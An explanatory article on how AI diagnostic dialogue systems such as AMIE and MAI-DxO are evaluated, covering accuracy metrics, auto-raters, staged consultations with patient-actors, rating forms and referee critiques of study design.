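# Human Evaluation of AI Diagnostic Dialogue Systems

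## What diagnostic dialogue systems are and how they are evaluated

A diagnostic dialogue system is software that interviews a person about a health complaint and then presents a ranked list of conditions that could explain it. Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis. The person describes the complaint in ordinary language. Recent systems mostly run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing.

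Researchers use automatic metrics and human evaluation to assess these systems, often in the same study. An automatic metric is a score computed without a person judging the conversation, for example by comparing the system's diagnosis with an answer key. In human evaluation, people talk to the system, judge its conversations, or both. The two methods can give different results because a system can reach the right diagnosis while confusing or alarming the patient, or conduct a pleasant interview and reach the wrong one.

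### What the system does in a consultation

Suppose a woman types that her chest hurts when she breathes in. Pneumonia could cause this, and so could a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. Asking about a recent long flight or a swollen leg helps to distinguish them, but she is unlikely to mention either unprompted, so the system has to lead the conversation. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weak point of language models, which tend to answer whatever the user has just asked when they should be gathering information.

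*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for diagnostic conversation, conducts a conversation with a patient. AMIE first collects the patient's basic details and main complaint. It then takes a history, choosing each question based on its current hypotheses and the information it still lacks. Before offering an assessment, it tries to strengthen or revise those hypotheses and summarizes the case so that the patient can correct mistakes. It then presents possible diagnoses, which in this study it framed as matters to discuss with a doctor. Finally, it checks that the patient has understood and answers further questions until the patient chooses to stop.

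Each step can go wrong in ways that the final list does not show. For example, a patient may answer only half of a two-part question, or agree with a summary she did not understand.

### Accuracy against an answer key

The commonest automatic metric is diagnostic accuracy. It takes two inputs, the system's diagnoses and an answer key with the correct diagnosis for each case. Since the system produces a ranked list, researchers often report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. Three invented cases show the arithmetic:

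| Correct diagnosis | The system's list, in order | Position of the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | Appendicitis, gastroenteritis, kidney stone | 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia, pleurisy, pulmonary embolism | 3 |
| Lyme disease | Influenza, glandular fever, lupus | Not on the list |

Top-1 and top-2 accuracy here are both one in three, or 33%, and top-3 accuracy is 67%. Accuracy never falls as k grows, so a top-10 result from one study is of little use for judging a top-1 result from another. At k = 3 the embolism case counts as a full success, although the first diagnosis listed was wrong and would mislead a patient who acted on it.

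The choice of k affects scores a good deal. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* reports that the open model Llama 3.1 listed the final diagnosis in 49 of 70 difficult cases (70%) but ranked it first in only 29 (41%). Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE listed the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it among the first three in 75%.

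Studies take the answer key from medical records and case reports, from the people who wrote the cases, or from experienced clinicians, according to the meta-analysis *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*. These sources are not equally reliable. The author of an invented case knows the answer because they chose it, while a medical record may hold only a doctor's best guess about a complaint that cleared up by itself.

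Accuracy also depends on which diagnostic task the researchers set. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that language models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at drawing up a differential, the list of possible diagnoses, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). A dialogue system needs to draw up a differential from its first few questions onward, while the diagnosis is still uncertain.

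### Text overlap and auto-raters

Other automatic metrics are based on the wording of the conversation. Text-overlap scores such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation, count the words or short phrases that the system's reply shares with a reference reply, typically what a human doctor wrote at the same point in a recorded conversation. If the doctor wrote "How long have you had the pain?", a system that asks "When did the pain start?" shares only two of its five words with the reference, though it asks for much the same information. The irrelevant question "How long have you had the car?" shares six of its seven words. Because the earlier turns all come from the recording, the score also doesn't measure how a patient would have responded to the system's own questions.

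An auto-rater is a language model that scores conversations or diagnoses in place of a human rater. It receives the transcript or diagnosis, scoring instructions, and sometimes the case file. Because it does not need a reference reply for comparison, it can score qualities that counting matching words cannot measure, such as whether a question was clear.

MAQuE, a benchmark by Gong and colleagues, combines several automatic metrics. An AI-simulated patient, a language model instructed to play a patient, reveals at most three facts per turn, sometimes vaguely or with an imperfect memory. The system being tested can question it for up to ten rounds. A separate model, GPT-5, then makes the diagnosis, so differences in accuracy reflect the questioning. String matching scores the diagnosis, a program counts the questions and the text consumed, and an auto-rater scores qualities such as relevance,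 clarity and empathy.

GPT-5 made the correct diagnosis in 40% of cases when given only the opening complaint and in 85% when given the full patient profile. When it used interviews conducted by the tested models, its accuracy fell between these figures. Interviews by Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4 led to almost the same accuracy, 65% and 66%, but the two models' empathy scores were 0.41 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was therefore a poor indicator of how a model conducted the interview. The empathy scores themselves may be unreliable, because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, both played the patient and assigned the scores.

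### MAI-DxO: accuracy and cost without a patient

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a prominent recent example of a system evaluated by accuracy and test cost. *Science* published a study of it on October 22, 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint behind the study, describes how a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One updates the differential diagnosis, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

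The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. The diagnostician, either the system or a physician in the comparison group, starts with a summary of two or three sentences and may ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case file and reveals only what the diagnostician requests. If the diagnostician orders a test that is not in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because in pilot runs the reply "Not Available" had served as a hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

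An automated rater called the Judge then compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would stay largely the same. In-house physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, mostly because they found it too strict. The cost figure is the estimated price of all tests plus $300 for each physician visit.

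EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that, in the *Science* version of the study, MAI-DxO got 83% of the complex cases right. The physicians' success rate was 22% when they worked from memory and 36% when they could look things up in books or online. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version tuned to reduce costs still scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

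These are strong results for choosing questions and tests. But the physicians worked without the specialist colleagues they could have consulted in a hospital, and no patients took part. The Gatekeeper replies in clinical language and does not simulate a patient's fear or forgetfulness. The cost measure also doesn't account for how many questions a patient would tolerate. One $300 visit covers all consecutive questions up to the next test order, so forty questions cost the same as four. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently.

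### How human ratings entered the field

The earliest widely used tools were symptom checkers, websites and apps that take a user through menus of symptoms and return possible conditions. Systems that accepted free language were still rare in 2018, when the review *Conversational agents in healthcare* (2018) found only 17 articles, covering 14 systems, that reported evaluations with users. That year Zhongyu Wei and colleagues published *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*; "task-oriented" means that the conversation serves a definite goal. *Conversational Assistants to support Heart Failure Patients* (2025) lists the four parts such systems typically had: one to interpret the user's words, one to track what the system still needed to know, one to choose the next action and one to phrase it. By 2022 there was enough of this work for Valizadeh and Parde (2022) to survey healthcare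 systems from a computer scientist's perspective in *The AI Doctor Is In*; earlier surveys had taken a non-technical, medical view. Researchers could score each part automatically, but a system might pick the right symptom to ask about and then phrase the question coldly or repeat itself. Measuring overlap with a reference reply was a poor test for either fault, so researchers used human ratings to assess them. According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2023), Shim and colleagues argued in 2021 that human-centered evaluation was essential for healthcare dialogue systems. Language models have since taken over the work of all four parts, and because they can phrase a question in many ways, comparison with a single reference reply is even harder to justify.

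### Three kinds of human evidence

"Human evaluation" covers three different kinds of evidence, and a study may collect one or all three. The AMIE clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues includes each kind.

**Ratings by the person who had the conversation.** The rater may be a patient, an ordinary user trying out the system, or a patient-actor trained to play a patient from a written scenario. In the AMIE study, patients filled in a questionnaire straight after the chat, with items on how the system had handled their concerns. Only these raters can report whether a question made sense to them or whether they held something back. They are less reliable judges of the medical content, and Brodeur and colleagues point to evidence that patients cannot always tell adequate advice from inadequate advice.

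**An outside reader, usually a clinician, can rate the transcript.** Three independent clinical evaluators rated the AMIE conversations. They also scored the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and from the primary care providers who saw the patients at the urgent care visit, without knowing which were AMIE's. A clinician reading the chest-pain interview would notice that the system never asked about a recent flight, but could only infer from what the woman typed whether she felt reassured.

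Researchers can measure what people understand or do after using the system. They might ask users to name the most likely condition and say how urgently they need care, or check later whether they sought it. These measures can reveal problems that ratings miss, since a user may praise the conversation and then stay at home with a condition that needs hospital care. In the AMIE study, researchers asked the doctors who saw the patients afterwards whether the transcript had changed their own behavior. This is closer to measuring what people do, but it still relies on the doctors' own accounts.

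A rater is a person who scores a conversation, whether or not they took part in it. Bias is a consistent tendency to score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the quality being rated, such as giving long replies higher marks. Averaging over more raters does not remove a bias they share.

Agreement is how often independent raters give the same case the same score. It can be modest even among experts. In an earlier evaluation that the Llama comparison used as its baseline, reviewers gave matching scores to only 66% of the differentials. Validity is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Raters can agree closely on a score that isn't valid. For example, if they all mistake length for empathy, their empathy scores will mostly reflect length.

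## Staged consultations with patient-actors

Scores from different conversations are hard to compare because the patients differ. If AMIE interviews a woman with a blood clot in the lung and a doctor interviews a man with indigestion, a gap between their scores may come from the cases rather than the interviewers. Medical schools have the same problem when they examine students, so they use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which tests clinical skill in timed consultations with patient-actors. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues adapted the OSCE for AMIE in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, April 2025). Google's researchers have since used versions of the same design to test AMIE with images, under a doctor's supervision, and over several visits.

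### How the examination works

Candidates in an OSCE rotate through a series of stations, commonly eight to twelve (supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*). At each station a patient-actor presents the same complaint to every candidate, who may have to take a history, examine the patient, interpret a test result or give advice. Examiners watch and score the candidate against a detailed checklist. Medical schools and licensing bodies use the format worldwide (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*). Unlike a written exam on the symptoms of a pulmonary embolism, an OSCE shows whether a student asks a patient about them.

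Staged consultations with patient-actors are well suited to testing AI diagnostic systems. As with any invented case, the correct diagnosis is known for certain. A doctor and an AI system can each interview a patient with the same story, and no patient is harmed if either one misses a condition such as a blood clot.

Tu and colleagues also wanted better criteria. Earlier researchers had mostly asked raters about broad qualities such as fluency, relevance or human likeness, although people who assess doctors have published checklists for history-taking and communication. Tu and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had judged an AI system in an OSCE or by the standards medical schools apply to physicians.

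### The 2025 study step by step

Of the 159 scenarios, 75 came from an OSCE laboratory attached to a medical school in India, 70 from a similar laboratory in Canada, and 14 from the sample papers of a British postgraduate examination. Each had a correct diagnosis, other acceptable diagnoses, and notes on what a good consultation would cover. The cases covered heart, lung, digestive, neurological, urinary and reproductive problems, as well as general internal medicine. The researchers left out pediatrics, psychiatry and hospital care. They gave the laboratories only general guidance on which conditions to choose, so that nobody could tune AMIE to the test in advance.

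Twenty patient-actors and 20 primary care physicians (PCPs) took part, half of each group in Canada and half in India. The PCPs had a median of 7 years of experience (range 3 to 25) after residency, the supervised training that follows medical school.

For each scenario, the patient-actor held two conversations by text chat, one with AMIE and one with a PCP from the same country. AMIE went first in about half the scenarios. An actor may play a part more fluently the second time, and alternating the order stops that from favoring one side. The actors were told to finish within 20 minutes. They did not know whether they were chatting with AMIE or a PCP, and neither was allowed to tell them.

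After each conversation, the actor filled in a questionnaire. The interviewer, either AMIE or a PCP, filled in a different one, ranking three to ten possible diagnoses, proposing tests and treatment, and saying whether the patient needed a video call or an in-person appointment.

The researchers then assigned three specialist physicians from a pool of 33 to score both consultations in each scenario, matching them to its medical field and region. They read both transcripts and both questionnaires in random order, with access to the answer key. The researchers took the median of the three ratings and used the specialists' majority vote to decide whether a diagnosis was correct. The 159 scenarios produced 318 conversations and 954 specialist assessments.

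### What the raters and the answer key showed

The patient-actors rated AMIE higher than the PCPs on 25 of 26 axes, and the specialists did so on 30 of 32. These differences were statistically significant. The actors' one exception was how the interviewer acknowledged mistakes, which applied to only 46 scenarios. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly on whether the interviewer made things up or was right to refer the patient for a video or in-person consultation.

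AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate than the PCPs'. The correct diagnosis appeared among its first *k* more often than among theirs, for every *k* from 1 to 10. AMIE was set up to offer ten diagnoses, while the PCPs offered about five on average, but its advantage remained significant at every *k* when its list in each scenario was cut to the length of the PCP's. By specialty, the advantage was significant at every *k* only for respiratory and internal medicine, and AMIE did not match the PCPs in the 15 urinary and reproductive cases.

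To separate the interview from the reasoning that followed it, the researchers also had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the PCPs' consultations. An auto-rater scored its accuracy as about the same as with its own interviews, and higher than the PCPs' accuracy from the same conversations. AMIE and the PCPs had therefore gathered equally useful information, but AMIE interpreted it better. They were also equally fast, both collecting enough for an accurate differential within the first ten turns.

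The two sets of interviews were about equally useful for diagnosis, but the patient-actors and the specialists who read the interviews preferred AMIE's on nearly every axis. Top-k accuracy could not have revealed that preference. It may mean that AMIE treated the patient better, or that raters responded to something else, such as its longer replies.

The scores are now dated because they come from an early version of AMIE, which ran on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. A preprint of the study circulated a year before *Nature* published it. Later teams at Google kept using the study's design, changing one part of it at a time.

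### Adding images, supervision and repeat visits

Saab and colleagues added images to the consultations because patients who message a doctor often send photographs. Their version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a later Google model that can interpret images. They built 105 scenarios, 35 with smartphone pictures of skin, 35 with electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and 35 with clinical documents such as blood results. The actor could upload the item during the chat. The researchers photographed half of the ECGs and documents on a computer screen with a phone, to imitate the poor-quality pictures that patients send.

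Saab and colleagues also tried to make the conversation matter to the diagnosis. For skin and heart cases, they picked images whose diagnosis was uncertain, and specialists wrote an accompanying history so that neither the image nor the history was sufficient alone. The skin photographs and ECGs came from real people, but the specialists invented most of the history afterwards, and Saab and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match what had happened to the real patient.

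Specialists rated AMIE higher than 19 primary care physicians on 7 of 9 axes for handling images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other axes. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate overall, but when the researchers split the cases by type, the advantage was statistically significant only for document cases. Each type had only 35 cases, so the study could easily have missed a real difference for skin or heart cases.

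In these studies AMIE gave its conclusions straight to the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a more cautious arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), takes the history but withholds individual medical advice. It drafts a summary, a differential diagnosis and a plan, which a PCP then reviews and can change. Across 60 scenarios the researchers compared it with two human groups working under the same restriction, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of PCPs. g-AMIE outperformed both at taking the history, summarizing the case and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the PCP's review of its work also led to better decisions. Doctors seldom interview a patient without offering an opinion. The researchers cautioned that the arrangement doesn't match existing practice and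 probably underestimates what the clinicians can do.

In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, June 2026), Liévin, Palepu and colleagues extended the staged consultations to three visits in each of 100 scenarios. At the second and third visits, the actor returned with new symptoms, test results or a response to treatment, and AMIE or one of 21 PCPs had to adjust the plan.

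Treatment plans are harder to grade than diagnoses because two competent doctors may reasonably choose different plans for the same patient. The researchers therefore based the scenarios on British clinical guidelines, gave both AMIE and the PCPs access to them, and had specialists judge the plans partly on how well they followed the guidelines. The specialists found AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit, compared with 72% for the PCPs. At the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%. The largest gap was in precision. At the first visit, 96% of AMIE's treatment recommendations were specific enough, with details such as the name of the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days, compared with 62% of the PCPs' recommendations.

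In the typical comparison on the broader qualities of managing a patient's care, the raters scored AMIE and the PCP equally, or could not score one of them, in about half of the cases. They preferred AMIE in 47% and the PCP in 7%.

A referee for the multi-visit study asked whether primary care physicians from Canada and India could fairly be marked on British guidelines. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers accepted that the physicians might have known these guidelines less well, but replied that they could consult the guidelines throughout, with no time limit once the conversation was over. This access helps with looking up a dose, but less with knowing during the chat which question the guideline would make important.

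The same file shows how quickly such results become outdated. At a referee's request, the researchers re-ran the study entirely in simulation, with AI replacing the actors and an auto-rater replacing the specialists. In that simulation, run before the staged study appeared in print, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general-purpose model with no added medical training, substantially outscored the tested version of AMIE, which was based on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

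### How well actors stand in for patients

The referees of the first *Nature* study questioned its staging most, and *Nature* published the exchange in another *Peer Review File*. One referee doubted that actors could speak for real patients about what matters to them. The referee also pointed out that many patients have trouble writing and reading messages, tell their story out of order, and answer questions in ways a doctor would not find logical.

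The choice of actors strengthens this objection. Tu and colleagues treat the actors' ratings as the view of a "lay participant", but the actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners with experience of OSCEs. They knew which symptoms a doctor listens for and had the words to describe them. In the study by Saab and colleagues, the chat window also displayed the scenario to the actor throughout the conversation. The woman in the earlier example might never connect her long flight with her chest pain, but an actor playing her would see the flight on the screen and could mention it when asked.

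AMIE and the PCPs met the same actors, whose clear answers probably made both look more accurate than they would with ordinary patients. The effect on the gap between them is harder to guess. Experienced doctors may be good at drawing a coherent story out of a confused or frightened person, and a staged consultation gives them little chance to show it. In further tests that the researchers added in reply to the referee, AMIE's accuracy fell most with AI-simulated patients who had poor English.

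The researchers agreed that the limitation applies to every OSCE, and they seem right to distinguish questions about the doctor's behavior from questions about the patient's state of mind. Illness may change how a person experiences a consultation in ways that an actor cannot reproduce. An actor can still judge whether a reply was rude, but is a less reliable judge of whether the doctor put the patient at ease, because the actor was never worried about having a clot.

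Patient-actors at the laboratories in Canada and India performed the same 40 scenarios, and neither AMIE's accuracy nor the PCPs' differed significantly between the two countries. This suggests that a well-written scenario presents much the same diagnostic problem wherever actors perform it, as an examination requires.

### What text chat does to the comparison

Peter Szolovits, another referee, doubted that typing in turns would be a natural way for patients to consult anyone, except in very limited circumstances. Remote consultations usually involve speech and often video. A patient on video can show a rash or how far a shoulder will move, and the doctor can see pain or distress in the patient's face.

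The researchers replied that text chat made the randomized, blinded design possible and is the most natural medium for a language model. Both points are fair. On a video call, the actor would know at once which interviewer was human. Text chat hid that difference, but it also removed the voice and gestures doctors normally use to communicate, and Tu and colleagues concede that this may have put the doctors at an unfair disadvantage.

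AMIE also had far more preparation for the chat format than the PCPs did. Its developers had trained it on thousands of simulated consultations set in an online chat, while the PCPs had two practice sessions, which the researchers say did not amount to formal training. The staged chats between PCPs and actors had far fewer turns than ordinary visits, averaging 20, compared with about 150 in the recordings of real appointments that the developers also used for training.

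Having to type probably explains more of AMIE's lead in communication than of its lead in diagnosis. AMIE could reach accurate diagnoses from the PCPs' chats, so typing did not stop the doctors from finding out what they needed to know. But warmth is harder to convey in text, because a doctor who would nod, pause or soften her voice in the surgery has to put all of that into typed sentences under time pressure.

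A referee of the multi-visit study raised a related concern about using the doctors as a benchmark. The referee, a physician, read two sample cases and found the PCP's conduct in one "highly questionable" because the doctor had jumped to a conclusion about a patient with rheumatoid arthritis without asking anything further. The referee showed the transcript to other physicians, who shared the concern. The researchers replied that they had chosen the two samples to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides. They added that doctors also vary in real practice, and that an OSCE probably exaggerates the variation.

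Part of the objection holds even if this reply is right. If an OSCE makes doctors more erratic, their OSCE scores are a poor estimate of how they usually treat patients, and "better than the PCPs" means better than PCPs taking an unfamiliar test. That claim is still useful, but it is narrower than the claim that AI outperforms doctors.

The same referee also tried AMIE in person and found it slow. It asked so many questions that it reminded the referee of a medical student who could not yet tell which ones mattered. The researchers blamed the delays on shared servers. They accepted that AMIE's questioning can differ from an experienced doctor's, but noted that the blinded actors and specialists had preferred its conversations. The referee's experience suggests that someone trying to reach a diagnosis with the system may notice faults that an actor working through a script would tolerate,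 though one person's impression doesn't outweigh ratings from 100 scenarios. The researchers eventually agreed to release all 120 scenarios (the 100 in the study and 20 used for preparation), which lets outsiders check how realistic the cases were.

### Too much disease

The referee who had questioned the use of actors considered the mix of cases the study's greatest weakness. The referee wrote that "well over 80%" of the work of assessing new symptoms in primary care is ruling out disease. Yet in the manuscript first submitted, the patient had a disease in all but three of the 149 scenarios. The exceptions included a woman seeking advice in an uncomplicated pregnancy and a person who had taken too much caffeine. The referee feared that a system built and tested this way could convince large numbers of healthy people that they were seriously ill and send them for unnecessary tests.

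The share of patients who are ill can greatly affect a system's measured accuracy. Suppose a system names the right disease for 90% of people who are ill but correctly reassures only half of those who are not. In a set of 159 cases where 147 patients are ill, it would be right about 87% of the time. If only one patient in five were ill, as the referee's estimate implies, the same system would be right 58% of the time.

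In response, the researchers commissioned ten more scenarios and ran them through the full procedure with actors, PCPs and specialists. Nine described patients with no current disease, such as a person whose constipation had cleared up. The tenth described a patient whose chest pain came from acid reflux they already knew they had. This brought the total to 159 scenarios, 12 of which (about 8%) involved no disease.

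AMIE again appeared more accurate than the PCPs in the ten new cases, but the difference was not significant, and so few cases were unlikely to settle the question. In a simple sign test, which counts only the cases where one side is right and the other wrong, AMIE would have had to win at least six of the ten and lose none to reach the usual threshold for significance. Tu and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that the case mix does not reflect primary care, and call for studies with different proportions of sick and healthy patients.

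A list that ranks "resolved constipation" below two bowel diseases also gets full credit for top-3 accuracy, though it could alarm a healthy patient. The specialists' axis on sending patients for further consultation addresses the referee's concern more directly, because raters could mark a referral as unnecessary. It was one of the two specialist axes on which AMIE had no significant advantage.

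The referee also thought the mix of specialties should reflect what generalists see day to day. The researchers replied that a realistic sample of primary care would be infeasible in an OSCE because it would require many more cases, including several versions of each disease to cover mild and severe forms, early and late stages, and different kinds of patient. They had instead pointed the laboratories to a review of the most common complaints in primary care and asked for conditions that a doctor could reasonably discuss by text.

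Scenario writers may also make disease too easy to recognize. In the multi-visit study, the physician referee called one case contrived. The patient had a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor of the adrenal gland, and showed its textbook signs of headache, sweating and high blood pressure from the start. The researchers said they had deliberately supplied ample clues to test whether the interviewer would recognize a rare condition that is dangerous to miss, and that other scenarios were less typical. That is a sensible aim for an examination, but most clinic patients with headaches and high blood pressure have something much more common, and the doctor has to decide how far to pursue the rare possibility in each.

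## Rating forms and what they show about a conversation

The 2025 AMIE study compared AMIE with primary care physicians on 58 axes, each a single item on a rating form, such as "showing empathy". The importance of a lead on most axes depends on what the items are, who scored them and how the raters turned a conversation into a number.

To choose the items, Tu and colleagues searched the literature and interviewed clinicians who examine OSCE candidates in Canada and India. They chose three published sets of criteria for judging doctors and added their own form for diagnosis and treatment.

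### The three published sources

The General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire (GMCPQ) comes from the UK's regulator of doctors. UK doctors use it to collect patient feedback for the periodic checks they must pass to keep practicing. Patients rate the doctor from "poor" to "very good" on matters such as politeness, listening and explaining the condition. They also answer yes or no to whether they would be completely happy to see the same doctor again. Tu and colleagues used the questionnaire unchanged.

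The UK's Royal College of Physicians tests physicians with the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES). The exam's criteria cover taking a history, explaining, and dealing with the patient's concerns. They also cover the diagnosis and the treatment plan, so a high score reflects more than good communication.

The Patient-Centered Communication Best Practice (PCCBP) form is based on a 2013 literature review in which King and Hoppe sorted the work of a medical interview into six functions: fostering the relationship, gathering information, providing information, making decisions, helping patients manage their illness and treatment, and responding to emotions. Each function has a list of behaviors that show it, such as asking open-ended questions or avoiding jargon.

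| Form | Axes scored by patient-actors | Axes scored by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| GMCPQ | 11 | 0 |
| PACES | 4 | 16 |
| PCCBP | 11 | 6 |
| Diagnosis and management (the researchers' own) | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 32 |

The actors scored four PACES axes: addressing the patient's concerns, confirming the patient's understanding, showing empathy and maintaining the patient's welfare. The specialists scored these too.

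### From criteria to five-point scales

Tu and colleagues had the specialists rate each of the six PCCBP functions on a single scale from "very poor" to "excellent", using the published behaviors as a guide. They thought a patient could judge only one of the functions, fostering the relationship. For that function, the actors answered yes or no to eleven behaviors, such as greeting the patient appropriately or showing interest in the patient as a person.

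For each PACES scale, the researchers described only scores of 1 and 5, drawing on the Royal College's published marksheets. In the preprint of the study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), a 1 for eliciting the presenting complaint (the problem that brought the patient in) means that the doctor "appears unsystematic, unpractised, and unprofessional", and a 5 means that the doctor was thorough, systematic, fluent and professional. For explaining information clearly, a 1 is described as "uses jargon".

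Many of these scales combine qualities that a doctor can have separately, such as thoroughness and fluency. On the scale for maintaining the patient's welfare, a 1 means the doctor both caused discomfort and put the patient's safety at risk, while a 5 means the doctor was respectful and sensitive and kept the patient safe. Neither description fits a doctor who kindly advises a patient having a heart attack to stay at home. One specialist might give that doctor a 2 for the danger and another a 4 for the kindness, and a reader couldn't tell their reasons from the scores alone.

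To limit such differences, the researchers tested drafts on clinicians, wrote instructions with example ratings of a sample conversation, and revised them until clinicians in the US, India and the UK were rating in similar ways. They describe the result as a pragmatic pilot and acknowledge that the axes are not exhaustive, that interpreting them is often subjective, and that social scientists have more developed methods for building and validating such a tool.

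Later teams have kept much of the wording. Saab and colleagues added a form for handling images, and Vedadi and colleagues added items on the quality of clinical notes and of the doctor's oversight. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes a "universal rubric" for every case, adapted from PACES with the same descriptions. Shared wording makes studies easier to compare, but it also repeats any flaw in a scale across studies. For their clinic study, Brodeur and colleagues changed "the doctor" to "the AI", so evaluators rated how empathic the AI was. That wording is accurate, but it rules out blinding and may lead evaluators to judge the AI by a different standard than they would a doctor.

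### What "cannot rate" does to the data

Every GMCPQ item includes the option "Cannot rate / Does not apply". If a rater chose it for either AMIE or the PCP, Tu and colleagues left that pair of consultations out of the statistical test for that axis. Excluding the pair is sensible when an item doesn't apply. For example, the axis on acknowledging mistakes applies only if the interviewer made a mistake and someone pointed it out.

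On the ten PACES axes for taking a history and explaining, the option for not giving a score includes "Doctor did not perform this" as a third part. A specialist who notices that the doctor never asked about family history can therefore choose this option instead of giving a 1, and the comparison then doesn't count the omission.

Suppose a PCP asks about family history in six of ten scenarios, scoring 4 each time, and skips it in the other four. AMIE asks in all ten and scores 3 each time. If the four skipped scenarios are left out of the PCP's average, the PCP leads by 4.0 to 3.0. If each omission counted as a 1, the PCP would average 2.8 and AMIE would lead. Leaving out omissions could distort the result in either direction, depending on who skipped more. Separate options for "does not apply" and "did not do this" would solve the problem by letting researchers drop the inapplicable cases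 and still penalize the omissions.

### Two consultations about the same chest pain

The supplement by Tu and colleagues prints both consultations for one scenario, so readers can see what the axes measure. The patient, Patricia Wilson, is a fictional 45-year-old smoker who had pain in the center of her chest while walking home after lunch, two hours before the chat. The answer key gives angina (chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart) or a type of heart attack as the probable diagnosis, with gallbladder disease and indigestion as plausible alternatives.

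The PCP's list of diagnoses began with acute coronary syndrome, an umbrella term for heart attacks and unstable angina, and AMIE's began with unstable angina. Specialists graded how close each diagnosis came to the answer key on a five-level scale, and the researchers counted the middle level, "closely related", or better as correct when calculating accuracy. Both opening diagnoses meet that standard, so the two consultations would score the same on top-1 accuracy, even though they read very differently.

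| | The PCP | AMIE | Axes that would record the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the pain | Asked about earlier episodes, other symptoms, and what made the pain better or worse | Asked only what it felt like | Eliciting the presenting complaint (PACES); gathering information (PCCBP) |
| Past illness | Asked, but did not learn of her gallstones | Learned that she had gallstones | Eliciting past medical history (PACES) |
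| Explanation | Named no possible cause | Explained angina and acid reflux, and which tests to expect | Explaining comprehensively (PACES); providing information (PCCBP); explaining your condition and treatment (GMCPQ) |
| Response to worry | Expressed sympathy, then warned that chest pain can be serious | Acknowledged that the news was worrying and gave reasons to act | Showing empathy (PACES); responding to emotions (PCCBP) |
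| Urgency | Advised the emergency room if the pain came back | Advised an immediate in-person evaluation | Appropriateness of the management plan (diagnosis and management) |

The PCP took the better history of the pain. Only the PCP learned that walking made it worse and rest eased it, the typical pattern of angina. AMIE told the patient that angina goes away with rest, but never asked whether resting had helped her.

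The PCP's questions were less careful in other ways. One message asked the patient to confirm that she did not have high blood pressure, diabetes, high cholesterol, a smoking history or a family history of heart attacks. A hurried patient could have answered no to all of these, but the actor knew the part and volunteered that she smoked and that her father had had a heart attack. When the PCP asked what medical conditions she had, the actor replied about medication, and the PCP followed up on her vitamins instead of repeating the question. The PCP still ranked gallbladder pain third without learning about her gallstones, while AMIE had been told about them and ranked gallbladder disease eighth.

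AMIE's explanation was fuller, though not always soothing. It called her age "reassuring" and in the next sentence wrote that her symptoms "ARE concerning". Neither interviewer asked what she was afraid of. The PACES axis on concerns covers both seeking them out and responding to them, so a strict rater could mark both interviewers down.

The most serious difference is in the final advice. The PCP wrote that the problem needed to be "escalated" but told her to go to the emergency room only if the pain returned. That advice could have delayed urgent treatment, because a heart attack is still possible after the pain stops. AMIE told her to get an immediate evaluation, with an ECG and blood tests, but when she replied that she would go to "the clinic", it accepted this and never mentioned an emergency department. The management plan axis covers emergency referral, so a specialist could fault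 both. The escalation axis might not capture the difference, because its options cover whether the doctor escalated and whether that was necessary, but not how soon.

A specialist could reasonably prefer the PCP's questions about the pain but AMIE's explanation and advice. This is one published pair out of 159, so it can't show how often either pattern occurred. It shows how much two consultations can differ even when both lists put the correct diagnosis first.

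### Did AMIE gather better information?

Across all the scenarios, the specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the PCPs on gathering information and on each PACES axis for history-taking. But when the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the PCPs' interviews, it diagnosed about as well as it did from its own.

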